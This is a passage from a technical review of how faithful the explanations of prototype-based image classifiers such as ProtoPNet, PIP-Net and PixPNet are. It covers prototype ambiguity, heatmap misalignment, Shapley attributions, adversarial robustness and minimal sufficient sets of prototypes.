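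A prototype picture doesn't show which property of the patch produced the score, because it displays the patch's colour, shape, texture and contrast all at once, along with traces of how the patch was recorded. Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototype explanations altogether, but they call for caution, especially in medical imaging. For most people, a bad match between two patches of tissue is much harder to notice than one between a head and a stomach.

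### Sharp pictures of arbitrary prototypes

Some networks, such as Li and colleagues' digit classifier, display a prototype by decoding its vector into a picture. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) tests how much such pictures reveal. The researchers took the prototypes from the last layer of a trained digit classifier, fixed them in a new, shallower network, and trained only the encoder, decoder and class weights. The new network was about as accurate as the old one. The researchers then repeated this with random vectors as prototypes, expecting worse results. Accuracy was again comparable, and the random prototypes decoded to sharp digits.

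This probably happened because the encoder learned to place digits near the fixed vectors, wherever they were, and the decoder learned to draw digits there. A sharp picture is therefore weak evidence that a prototype's stored numbers are meaningful. The explanation could still be true, because the network may use the distance to the prototype.

In another experiment, a network with four prototypes separated zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One prototype decoded to a clear 0, but its class weights favoured "other digits" by 66% to 34%. The twelve test images closest to it were all well-formed, correctly classified zeros. The decoded image matched these images and was misleading only about the prototype's role in the decision, much like the 2 in Li and colleagues' network that counted mainly towards 7. An auditor who can read the weights will catch this mistake, but would not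 have found the JPEG artefacts that way.

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports that a bird classifier kept about 85% accuracy with prototypes taken from photographs of cars, and that tampered models can still show ordinary-looking prototypes.

### Training for steadier scores

Adversarial training can make an encoder more resistant to small image changes that move its latent vectors too far. It adds carefully chosen noise to the training images so that the network learns to give the right answer despite it. Hoffmann and colleagues tried a fast version on two of their ProtoPNets. With ResNet-18, the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack fell from 99.5% to 34.0%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3%. With ResNet-34, the attack's success rate fell from 93.0% to 27.0% and accuracy from 79.6% to 58.8%. Few people would accept a loss of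 about 20 percentage points in accuracy for explanations that an attacker can still corrupt in more than a quarter of cases.

That was a first attempt with a method designed to protect class predictions, and later results are more encouraging. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) tested AudioProtoPNet, a prototype network for recordings, with noise aimed at its latent vectors. Its score combines the stability of the network's answers with that of its vectors, and higher is better. The better of two kinds of adversarial training raised the score from 0.27 to 0.65 at a medium noise strength, and from 0.12 to 0.57 at double that strength. Adversarial training also helped the classifiers cope with recordings unlike those in the training data, so greater stability does not always reduce accuracy.

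Random compression during training hurt accuracy much less. Compared with ordinary ProtoPNets, accuracy on clean photographs rose by 0.6 points with ResNet-18, fell by 1.9 with ResNet-34 and barely changed with VGG-19. The similarity scores also became much steadier, though Hoffmann and colleagues say the problem did not disappear completely. This remedy works only for a cue the developer already suspects, such as compression that differs between classes, but an audit often has to find cues that nobody suspected.

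Stable scores may still rest on a property that the viewer doesn't have in mind. PIP-Net is trained for such stability, and Schlinge and colleagues found that its prototypes were the most robust to low-level changes among the designs they compared, in both location and activation. But *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes whose example patches show no single clear concept, and proposes splitting these prototypes into separate concepts with the user's help. A viewer who sees one patch from a mixed prototype can't know that the prototype also responds to something else.

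### Changing one property at a time

Six months before Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, had already pointed out that human and learned similarity can differ, and proposed a way to measure what drives a score. They make five altered copies of each image. One has shifted hues, one has weaker colours and one has lower contrast. In the fourth, a wave-like warp distorts the shapes, and in the fifth, a noise filter smooths away fine texture. The network then scores each copy against the prototype at the same place as before. The importance of a property for that image is the drop in the score:

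importance = score of the original − score of the altered copy

To measure the prototype's general behaviour, they average these drops over all training images, weighting each by the original score. Suppose a prototype scores 4 on one image and 1 on another, and shifting the hues lowers these scores by 1.2 and 0.1 respectively. The plain average drop is 0.65. The weighted average is (4 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.98, which better reflects the image where the prototype's pattern is present.

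Nauta and colleagues applied this to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. One prototype seemed to represent webbed feet, but it depended mostly on hue and little on shape. The best-matching test images from another species confirmed that it responded to red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its closest matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four white pelican prototypes looked much alike to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

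Because the method changes the input and measures the result, it provides evidence that a picture alone does not, but its results still need careful interpretation. Nauta and colleagues adjust the strength of each alteration so that all five move the latent vectors by the same average distance. This makes prototypes comparable with one another, but it largely removes any difference in the network's overall sensitivity to hue and shape. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing texture can blur an outline. The statistical check of whether the results carry over to new images is hard to accept as written. Nauta and colleagues report no significant difference between importance scores from training and test images, but they give tiny p-values, which would normally indicate a significant difference.

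The method also tests only five properties, and compression artefacts are not among them, though the smoothing filter might remove some. An auditor who suspected compression could easily add it as a sixth by compressing or cleaning the image and checking whether the score changes. Hoffmann and colleagues found the effect in essentially this way.

### More examples and captions

Designers of prototype networks have also tried to make the explanation less ambiguous. *This Looks Like Those*, a 2023 paper that Rudin co-wrote, shows several patches for each prototype so that viewers can look for what they share. It gives the example of the chestnut-sided warbler, where many patches with a yellow crown make it clear that the crown matters. Seeing several patches can help viewers rule out a property that varies among them, but not separate properties that always occur together, such as the colour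 and position of a crown. If all the images of a species were compressed, their patches would also share the compression artefacts. As *This looks like what?* points out, the viewer still has to infer which concept the network is comparing.

Captions would spare the viewer that step. Wan, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, build their network on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared latent space. They use that space to compare image regions with phrases from a list, such as "black eye" or "gray crown", and to attach phrases to the prototypes. They can first adjust the model to match attributes to regions if the training images come with lists of attributes.

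A caption such as "grey crown" is chosen because the phrase lies near the prototype's vector in latent space, so it relies on closeness in that space just as the match it is supposed to explain does. The procedure doesn't check whether the score would drop if the crown were no longer grey. The caption could therefore describe the patch correctly but still be wrong about what produced the score. Nauta and colleagues' method could test the caption by altering the property it names. A caption drawn from a list of bird attributes also can't mention image compression, even if compression affects the score.

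Another option is to measure whether the displayed pairs look alike at all. People can rate them, and Kim and Ha use two automatic measures, LPIPS and DISTS, that approximate human judgement. On these measures, the examples their network retrieved were on average 17% closer to the input than those of the best rival, ProtoPFormer. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) argues that such measures give only one crude overall number, and it introduces a measure that compares images in a respect described in writing. Two photographs of horses can then be rated similar in pose but different in the colour of the ground. Similarity measures can flag explanations whose pictures plainly don't match, but they can't establish why the network matched the rest, since two compressed images of heads of the same species look alike even if the network matched them on the compression.

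### Separate prototypes for colour

The most thorough answer is to build the network so that a property can affect the score only through its own channel. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) does this for colour. One branch receives the photograph in greyscale and scores shape and texture. The other receives a version shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and scores each pixel separately, using only its colour. The network multiplies the two scores at each location, so a good match needs both to be high. If a bird's head has the right shape but the wrong colour, the explanation can show a high score for shape and a low score for colour.

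To test how much colour matters, Pach and colleagues rotated the hues of the test photographs without changing how bright each pixel appears to people. PIP-Net's accuracy on the birds fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. LucidPPN's grey branch alone stayed at 80.3% because its input did not change. Colour is a reasonable cue, and birdwatchers use it too, but PIP-Net's example patches do not show that a change of hue alone would lower its accuracy by 31 points. LucidPPN's two scores let a user see how far each match depends on colour.

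The separation does not reduce accuracy much. LucidPPN was 2.8 points less accurate than PIP-Net on birds and 1.4 points less on dogs, but more than 3 points more accurate on cars and on flowers. Adding the colour branch made no difference on cars, where the grey branch alone and the full network both reached 91.7%. This is probably because the same model of car comes in many colours.

Pach and colleagues acknowledge that LucidPPN's grey branch still mixes shape, texture and contrast. It also retains brightness, so a yellow crown can still register as a pale one. If someone trained LucidPPN on the half-compressed bird dataset, the grey branch would also receive the compression artefacts, and the explanation would present any match that relied on them as a match in shape and texture.

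## Does the highlighted region show what the score depends on?

When ProtoPNet draws a box around a bird's head, a viewer assumes that the pixels in the box produced the similarity score. An auditor can test this assumption without judging whether the head resembles the prototype. If the assumption is true, changing the pixels outside the box should not affect the score, and erasing the pixels inside it should lower the score.

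### How much of the image one cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell in a convolutional network is the area of the image that can affect it. A convolutional filter computes each output cell from a small window of its input, often 3 by 3 cells. With windows of that size, a cell in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels. A cell in the second layer depends on 3 by 3 cells of the first, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels, and a third layer extends this to 7 by 7. Most networks also halve the grid's width and height several times. After each halving, neighbouring cells lie twice as many pixels apart, so the receptive field grows faster.

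ProtoPNet's heatmap does not account for this growth. Each of its 49 cells stands for a square 32 pixels wide at the same position in the photograph. But Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that in most of the encoders used for earlier prototype networks, the average cell's receptive field is the entire image. The smallest average they found was about 70% of the image, for an encoder called VGG19.

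A cell's receptive field shows only which pixels could affect its score. Pixels near the centre of the field usually reach the cell through many more paths than pixels at the edge, so they often affect the score more. The cell's position is therefore a reasonable first guess at which part of the image its score depends on.

### A corner that had no effect

Wolf and colleagues prove that this guess can be completely wrong, using a network small enough to work through by hand. The input is a 3 by 3 image whose top-left pixel is 1 and whose other pixels are 0. The network has two layers, each with a 3 by 3 filter whose top-left weight is 1 and whose other weights are 0, so each output cell copies the value one step up and to the left of its position. A border of zeros surrounds each layer's input.

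1. The first layer's filter moves one cell at a time. The centre cell of its output copies the top-left pixel, so the 1 is now in the centre of a 3 by 3 grid.
2. The second layer's filter moves two cells at a time, so it stops only at the four corners. At the bottom-right corner it copies the 1 from the centre. At the other three it copies zeros from the border.
3. The output is a 2 by 2 grid with a 1 in its bottom-right cell. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image marks the bottom-right corner.

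The 1 came from the opposite corner. The bottom-right pixel has no effect on any cell, because neither filter copies it. The example shows that a cell's position in the grid can't prove where its value came from. It doesn't show how often real heatmaps are wrong, because training on photographs is unlikely to produce filters like these.

Wolf and colleagues also compare the heatmaps with six axioms from earlier work on attribution methods, which give each pixel a share of the credit for a model's output. They call an explanation faithful if it satisfies all six. They find that ProtoPNet violates four:

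- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to the difference in output between the image and a reference input. The heatmap colours pixels according to all 49 scores, but the network uses only the highest, so the colours don't add up to it.
- **Dummy:** a pixel that can't affect the output must get a share of zero. In the counterexample, such a pixel lies in the marked corner.
- **Sensitivity:** a pixel that does affect the output must get a share other than zero. Cropping to the top 5% of the map drops every other pixel, including some that matter.
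- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its shares must be the same weighted sum of theirs. ProtoPNet takes a logarithm between the distances and the class totals, so shares of the distances don't add up to shares of the totals.

The other two axioms require equal shares for interchangeable pixels and identical shares for two models that always give the same outputs. The dummy violation is the most serious because it can lead an auditor to look at the wrong part of the image. The linearity violation matters least because the class total is still a weighted sum of the similarity scores, and an explanation can start from those.

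### Dividing the score among the pixels

Wolf and colleagues replace the heatmap with Shapley values, which come from game theory and satisfy all six axioms. The calculation starts with every pixel set to a fixed baseline value, such as black, and restores the real pixels one at a time. A pixel's Shapley value is the change in output when it is restored, averaged over every possible order. Suppose a score is the product of two pixels, both equal to 1, and the baseline is 0. Restoring either pixel first leaves the score at 0, and restoring the other then raises it to 1. Each pixel comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

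The exact calculation needs the network's output for every subset of pixels, which is impossible for a photograph. Wolf and colleagues use an approximation that still takes about 90 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. They also remove ProtoPNet's logarithm and replace its sigmoid, a smooth curve that keeps the latent values between 0 and 1, with a function that cuts values off at 0 and 1. They don't compare accuracy with and without these changes, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

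They tested eight models: three encoders on birds, the same three on dogs, and two others on chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or healthy lungs. For each prototype they examined, they started with its source image, whose distance to the prototype is zero. They set the most important pixels to 0 one by one, as ranked by either the heatmap or the Shapley values, and measured how far the distance grew. With the ResNeXt50 encoder on birds, the measure was 0.00045 for the heatmap and 3.72 for the Shapley values. The Shapley values did better by a factor of about 1,050 to 12,800 in seven of the models. The factor was far larger in the eighth, an X-ray model whose 14 prototypes had collapsed into three during training.

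The factors are this large partly because the heatmap's results are close to zero. Removing the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest barely changed the distance, which is itself strong evidence against the heatmap. On the X-rays, almost all the prototype heatmaps marked the background, whereas the Shapley values marked parts of the lungs, heart and spine. But the Shapley maps of birds and dogs spread across much of the image, including the background, so no small crop could represent the prototype. Wolf and colleagues concede that their maps are harder to interpret.

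### What the axioms leave open

Satisfying the axioms does not settle which pixels deserve the credit, because Shapley values depend on the baseline. Suppose a score is high when the left pixel is dark and the right one is bright:

score = (1 − left) + right

In the image, the left pixel is 0 (black) and the right one is 1 (white), so the score is 2. An all-black baseline scores 1. The left pixel is already black, so restoring it changes nothing, and the right pixel gets all the credit for the rise to 2. An all-white baseline also scores 1, but it gives the left pixel all the credit, and both attributions satisfy every axiom.

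With a black baseline, a black pixel never gets credit, even if the network relies on its darkness. The choice of baseline also affects how to read Wolf and colleagues' test, which replaces removed pixels with 0. If their Shapley values also use 0 as the baseline, the test makes the kind of change those values are calculated to predict.

The axioms also allow two different models to have the same map. If a score is the average of two pixels instead of their product, and both pixels are 1, each pixel again gets 0.5. Erasing one pixel halves the average but reduces the product to zero. An auditor who wants to know how a score would change without the marked region therefore has to erase it and recompute the score.

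The axioms help rule out bad maps, such as one that gives credit to a pixel that has no effect on the score. But a map that satisfies them is faithful only relative to its baseline, so the auditor needs to know what that baseline was.

### Drawing a better picture of the same network

Methods that need less computation can also trace a score back to the pixels. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot et al., 2023) tests two of them on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. Both methods use the network's weights, whereas enlarging the heatmap does not. ProtoPNet's code computes the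 receptive fields but never uses them.

Xu-Darme and colleagues masked up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels a method ranked highest, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. In the table, 200 means masking had no effect, and lower numbers mean the method found pixels that mattered more to the score. The first number in each cell is for the prototypes' source images, and the second is for test images. All four networks use a ResNet50 encoder.

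| Network | Enlarged heatmap | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 74 / 132 | 62 / 121 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 91 / 176 | 68 / 141 | 61 / 136 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 196 / 190 | 181 / 164 | 153 / 130 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 192 / 181 | 175 / 168 | 150 / 142 |

For ProtoTree, masking the pixels that the enlarged heatmap marked had almost no effect. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, the enlarged heatmap did only moderately worse than PRP, a far smaller gap than the factor of over 1,000 that Wolf and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Wolf and colleagues measure the distance itself, while ProtoPNet's score falls steeply as soon as the distance rises above zero, so even a poor choice of pixels can lower the score considerably on a prototype's source image. Cropping also makes a badly placed box more likely to land on the bird.

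An inaccurate heatmap can make a sound network look faulty. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its marked pixels lay on the bird. In the enlarged heatmaps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matches in test images counted as background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. An auditor using the enlarged heatmaps could have rejected ProtoTree for relying on branches and sky. However, a patch with 90% of its marked pixels on the background would not count as background under the 5% threshold, so the PRP figures don't show that ProtoTree ignores the background.

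Switching to PRP or SmoothGrad doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because the network stays the same. But the choice between methods isn't settled. When Carmichael and colleagues tested a shortened ResNet50, PRP ranked the pixels worse than the enlarged heatmap did.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

If a score depends on the whole image, no small box can accurately show what it depends on. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged heatmap. They then searched, in 40 small steps, for a change to the pixels outside the box that would lower the score. If the box had contained everything the score depended on, the search would have failed.

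Changing pixels outside the marked region lowered ProtoPNet's score by 23.7% on average and reduced its accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. These changes were deliberately harmful, like Hoffmann and colleagues' noise, so an ordinary change of background would probably have a smaller effect. Still, the results disprove the claim that only the pixels in the marked region matter.

In their repair, Sacha and colleagues cover random rectangles of some photographs with grey or noise during training, so that the network learns to use local evidence. They also pass each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the marked region masked, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. The table shows each design with ordinary training and in its best repaired version, including ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes. All figures are percentages, and a box shift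 of 0 means the box didn't move.

| Design | Score lost | Box shift | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 → 1.7 | 24.0 → 8.5 | 76.4 → 76.5 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 → 0.1 | 16.0 → 9.0 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 → 8.4 | 31.8 → 30.0 | 80.8 → 81.2 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 → 1.7 | 27.7 → 20.7 | 82.5 → 82.9 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

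None of these repaired versions lost accuracy on unaltered photographs. The second pass adds about 40% to the training time, while covering rectangles adds very little. For TesNet, the rectangles alone gave the best result. Too strong a penalty can lower accuracy, and the strongest one reduced ProtoTree's to 72.4%.

TesNet resisted the attack well even without the repair, and it still did when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training terms. They therefore attribute the resistance to TesNet's similarity measure, which projects the latent vector onto the prototype instead of computing a distance. This suggests that a simple design choice can prevent much of the problem. But the receptive fields are as large as before, so although the repaired networks depend less on distant pixels in this test, a different change to those pixels might still succeed.

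### Networks that limit what a score can depend on

Carmichael and colleagues obtain a guarantee by using only the earlier layers of standard encoders, where receptive fields are smaller. Their network, PixPNet, also replaces the enlarged heatmap with a map that gives each cell's score to every pixel in that cell's exact receptive field. Where receptive fields overlap, a pixel keeps the highest score.

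Shrinking the receptive field lowers accuracy somewhat. With a VGG13 encoder, PixPNet identified 78.1% of uncropped bird photographs when the average receptive field covered 33.5% of the image, and 75.3% when it covered 9.7%. Two other VGG encoders also lost about three percentage points when Carmichael and colleagues cut them off one stage earlier. The most accurate PixPNet reached 81.8%, but its average receptive field is the whole image, so the only region guaranteed to contain everything a score depends on is the entire photograph. That region can't single out a part such as the beak.

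Carmichael and colleagues compared the heatmaps by starting with random pixels and restoring the real ones in order of importance according to each heatmap. For the VGG13 network with the small receptive field, the score returned to its original level after 13.0% of the pixels were restored using their map, and after 84.1% using the enlarged one. They also found that ProtoPNet's code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training. Published accuracies for ProtoPNet and its successors may therefore be somewhat too high, which would make repairs appear to reduce accuracy more than they do.

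Using only the early layers works less well for vision transformers, because their tokens exchange information from the first layer on. To test how much existing transformer designs rely on this exchange, Tomczyk and colleagues encoded each explained region on its own. Accuracy on birds fell from 82.9% to 42.6% for ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder, and from 82.5% to 0.7% for ProtoViT.

Part of the drop may occur because the networks never saw isolated regions in training. To check, Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers of each network on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer, which finds object parts without labels, had fallen from 88.8% to 55.9%. Retraining brought it back to 85.1%, so its regions contain most of the evidence it needs. ProtoPNet recovered only to 54.3%.

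Tomczyk and colleagues also erased each region and measured how much of the evidence originally attributed to it remained. When they painted the region in the image's mean colour, 66% to 86% remained for the five prototype and part-based designs. The result depended on what replaced the region, as it does for Shapley values. For PDiscoFormer, 66% remained with the mean colour but 108% with a blurred copy. For IsoPartFormer, their own design, 6% remained with the mean colour, and this remainder can only come from the painted region itself.

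The table compares the repairs by what they change and what they cost in accuracy.

| Repair | What changes | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRP or SmoothGrad (Xu-Darme and colleagues) | Only the picture | None |
| Shapley values (Wolf and colleagues) | The picture, the score formula and the function that bounds the latent values | Not measured |
| Masking during training (Sacha and colleagues) | The trained weights | Gains of 0.1 to 1.0 points on birds |
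| Smaller receptive fields (Carmichael and colleagues) | The encoder and the picture | Loss of about 3 points on birds for stopping one stage earlier |
| Isolated parts (Tomczyk and colleagues) | The whole design | Loss of 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars |

A misplaced box is an error in the visualization, which an auditor with access to the trained network can correct by tracing the score back through the weights. If the score depends on pixels far from the box, the fault is in the network itself. A better visualization can reveal this dependence, but reducing it requires retraining, and ruling it out requires a network with limited receptive fields or isolated regions.

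### What newer systems do

Designers have been slow to adopt these repairs. Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ProtoMask* that, as far as they knew, all recent prototype models still combined large networks with simple methods for drawing the maps. Their model uses a separate program to divide the image into segments, crops the image around each segment, and encodes each crop separately. It then draws its explanations with PRP. The score for a crop can't depend on anything outside that crop, regardless of what the explanation marks within it.

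ProtoMask identified 73.0% of the birds, compared with 68.6% for a ProtoPNet trained in the same way on cropped photographs. But its prototypes matched the same body part consistently only 6.1% of the time, compared with 47.1% for ProtoPNet. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the segments, which vary from image to image and often cover most of the bird. Even if a region accurately shows what the score depends on, it is less useful when it covers nearly the whole bird.

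Other recent systems still rely on a cell's position. *Personalized Interpretability* builds on PIP-Net and treats each cell as a small region of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses interpolation to find the point in the image that corresponds to each cell. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), which uses prototypes to predict activity in the brain's visual areas, enlarges an 8 by 8 map to show which parts of a scene drive each area. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) criticises ProtoPNets with transformer encoders because their heatmaps mostly mark the background. These networks may in fact rely on the background, but Xu-Darme and colleagues' results for ProtoTree show that the heatmaps could be inaccurate instead.

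*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) is an exception because it displays each prototype's receptive field. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) goes further by using an encoder whose cells each depend on only 33 by 33 pixels. It studies networks that first predict named attributes of a bird, such as the colour of its crown, and then the species. It tested whether an attribute's strongest response lay closer to the right body part than to another one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The rate was 51.9% when the training labels described whole species and 56.9% when they described individual photographs. The small receptive field guarantees that the response came from the marked window, but the window was often nearer the wrong part of the bird.

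## Do the displayed prototypes account for the decision?

A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species adds up the scores of 2,000 prototypes, but an explanation usually shows only about ten. Even if every heatmap were accurate, they could leave out the matches that determined the prediction. Testing for this requires only the model's scores and weights, so it is easier than testing likeness or location.

### Keeping only the highest scores

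The simplest test is to keep only the k highest-scoring prototypes for each image and check whether the network still chooses the same class, whether or not that class is correct. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) did this with bird photographs in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, using nine values of k from 1 to 100. If ten prototypes reproduce nearly all of a network's decisions, displaying those ten summarizes its decisions fairly.

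ProtoPNet needed relatively few of its prototypes to reach the same decisions as it did with all of them. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with its top ten prototypes and 39% with 100 of its 202. This may be because ProtoPool shares prototypes among classes, and a prototype common to several species does little to distinguish between them. When Davoodi and colleagues later asked people to guess the networks' answers from ten prototypes, they used only photographs for which the top ten gave the same decision as the full set, which excluded most of ProtoPool's decisions.

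Discarding a prototype amounts to setting its score to zero, so the test shows only that the top ten matches produce the class when no other prototype matches the image. Another photograph with the same ten matches could get a different class, because it might also match other prototypes.

### When a list of matches guarantees the class

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, taken from formal logic. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that is sufficient for the model's answer, meaning that every input consistent with those facts gets the same class. Earlier work used facts about pixels, which makes the calculation extremely slow. Soria and colleagues use facts about latent space, such as a prototype's similarity score. Their set is sufficient if every latent representation consistent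 with it gets the same class.

They illustrate the problem with a network that has five prototypes and distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

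The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation with one prototype would show the royal's beak. Suppose another bird has the same scores, except that it scores 6 on the emperor's beak and 7 on the neck patch. The royal's beak is still its best match, so it gets the same explanation, but the network classifies it as an emperor by 137 to 115.

To find a sufficient list, Soria and colleagues proceed as follows:

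1. List the prototype with the highest score. Every unlisted prototype must then score between zero and the lowest score on the list.
2. For each rival class, work out the worst case that the list allows. Unlisted prototypes that favour the rival get the maximum score, and those that favour the predicted class get zero.
3. If the predicted class still beats every rival, stop. Otherwise, add the prototype with the next highest score and repeat.

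If the list shows only the royal's beak, every other prototype could score up to 8, and in the worst case emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch lowers that maximum to 3, and royal then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so two prototypes are enough to account for the decision. The neck patch is evidence for emperor, but it is on the list because its score of 3 limits every prototype below it. Someone who saw only the two pictures would not know that nothing else scored above 3, which the list needs to be sufficient.

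### How long the lists are

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with ten prototypes per class on seven image datasets. The average sufficient list had fewer than ten prototypes only for handwritten digits (8.8). It had 24.9 for cars, 239.3 for birds, and 896.6 of the network's 1,000 prototypes for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

They conclude that nearly all of the usual ten-prototype explanations from these models are misleading, but the averages don't fully support this. Correctly classified cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may well have been enough for many of them. Wrong answers needed more, averaging 140.6 for cars and 352 for birds, probably because a wrong answer tends to win by a narrow margin. An auditor could therefore treat an unusually long list of prototypes as a sign that the answer is doubtful.

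The follow-up paper, *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to other designs, including one whose prototypes are Gaussian distributions instead of points, each with its own width. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a sufficient list and, in brackets, the percentage of the network's prototypes this represents.

| Design | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
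| ProtoPNet | 314 (15.7%) | 199 (19.5%) | 99 (26.6%) |
| ProtoPool | 67 (30.5%) | no trained model | no trained model |
| PIP-Net | 18 (2.3%) | 135 (17.6%) | 131 (17.0%) |
| TesNet | 58 (2.9%) | 295 (28.9%) | 16 (4.4%) |
| Gaussian | 95 (4.7%) | 257 (25.2%) | 63 (17.1%) |

Most of PIP-Net's weights are zero, and a method suited to this starts with every prototype that counts towards the predicted class. It cuts the average list to 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for pets. Pruning the networks first would also shorten the lists, but Soria and colleagues did not do so.

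ProtoPNet does well on Davoodi and colleagues' test but needs very long lists here, because the stricter standard allows almost 2,000 unlisted prototypes to take their least favourable scores at once. The ProtoPool results are harder to reconcile. A sufficient list must cover the case where all unlisted scores are zero, so any decision with a sufficient list of 100 prototypes or fewer should pass the simpler test at 100. ProtoPool's lists average 67 prototypes, so most decisions probably should have passed, but Davoodi and colleagues found that only 39% did. The gap may exist because the two teams trained their own networks. Auditors should therefore run both tests on the network they are auditing instead of relying on published figures for its design.

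Finding these lists took an average of 0.03 to 2.1 seconds per image. Soria and colleagues also tried to rule out impossible worst cases using the geometry of latent space. If a cell is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the cell must be between 4 and 6 from the second. Each fact is the distance between one cell and one prototype, and a bird photograph has 98,000 such distances. In the 2025 experiments, this method needed about 671 of them for correctly classified birds, but all 98,000 for misclassified ones. In 2026, it took an average of 214 seconds per bird photograph for ProtoPNet, and a refinement that intersects spheres took about 41 minutes. Both methods exceeded the time limit on birds for TesNet and the Gaussian design.

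A sufficient list guarantees the class only in terms of latent space. Names such as "royal's beak" help readers follow the penguin example, but the network neither receives nor produces them. If a network responds to JPEG artefacts, as Hoffmann and colleagues' did, every score on a sufficient list may depend on those artefacts. Soria and colleagues acknowledge that nothing links the prototypes to human concepts. They also acknowledge that lists of thousands of facts are too long for people to use, though they regard the length as a finding about the networks.

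Another approach is to use fewer prototypes. *ProtoSolo* (2025) bases each class's score on a single prototype and reports that earlier designs need eight or more to explain one class. One image then shows all the positive evidence for the predicted class, but explaining why the network didn't choose another class still requires that class's score.

### Weights and missing evidence

Explanations often rank prototypes by similarity, but a prototype's contribution is its similarity multiplied by its weight. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) reports that PIP-Net's weights on the bird data averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. With those weights, a blue jay prototype scoring 0.6 would contribute 8.5 points, more than the 7.8 from a green jay prototype scoring 0.9. In one of the paper's examples,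 PIP-Net mistook a fish crow for a common raven. The most similar prototype showed feathers and correctly pointed to the crow, but a less similar raven prototype, showing a hooked beak, contributed more because its weight was larger. An auditor who looked only at the most similar prototype would not see why the network made the mistake.

Saralajew and colleagues replaced PIP-Net's final layer with one whose weights are easier to compare. For each class, a prototype has one weight for being present and one for being absent, and all of a class's weights add up to 1. With scores between 0 and 1, a prototype contributes

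weight for presence × score + weight for absence × (1 − score)

For example, the absence of a cardinal's broad beak can count as evidence for a vermilion flycatcher. If the broad beak scores 0.1 and its absence has a weight of 0.2, the absence adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18 to the flycatcher's total.

This network classified 87.8% of the birds correctly, but only 28.6% when the researchers removed the weights for absence. They attribute the drop to the loss of evidence from absence. However, the original PIP-Net reached 84.3% with only positive weights, so the low figure probably results from both losing that evidence and forcing the weights to add up to 1. Saralajew and colleagues call such networks only "partially interpretable", even with their own final layer, because the encoder remains opaque.

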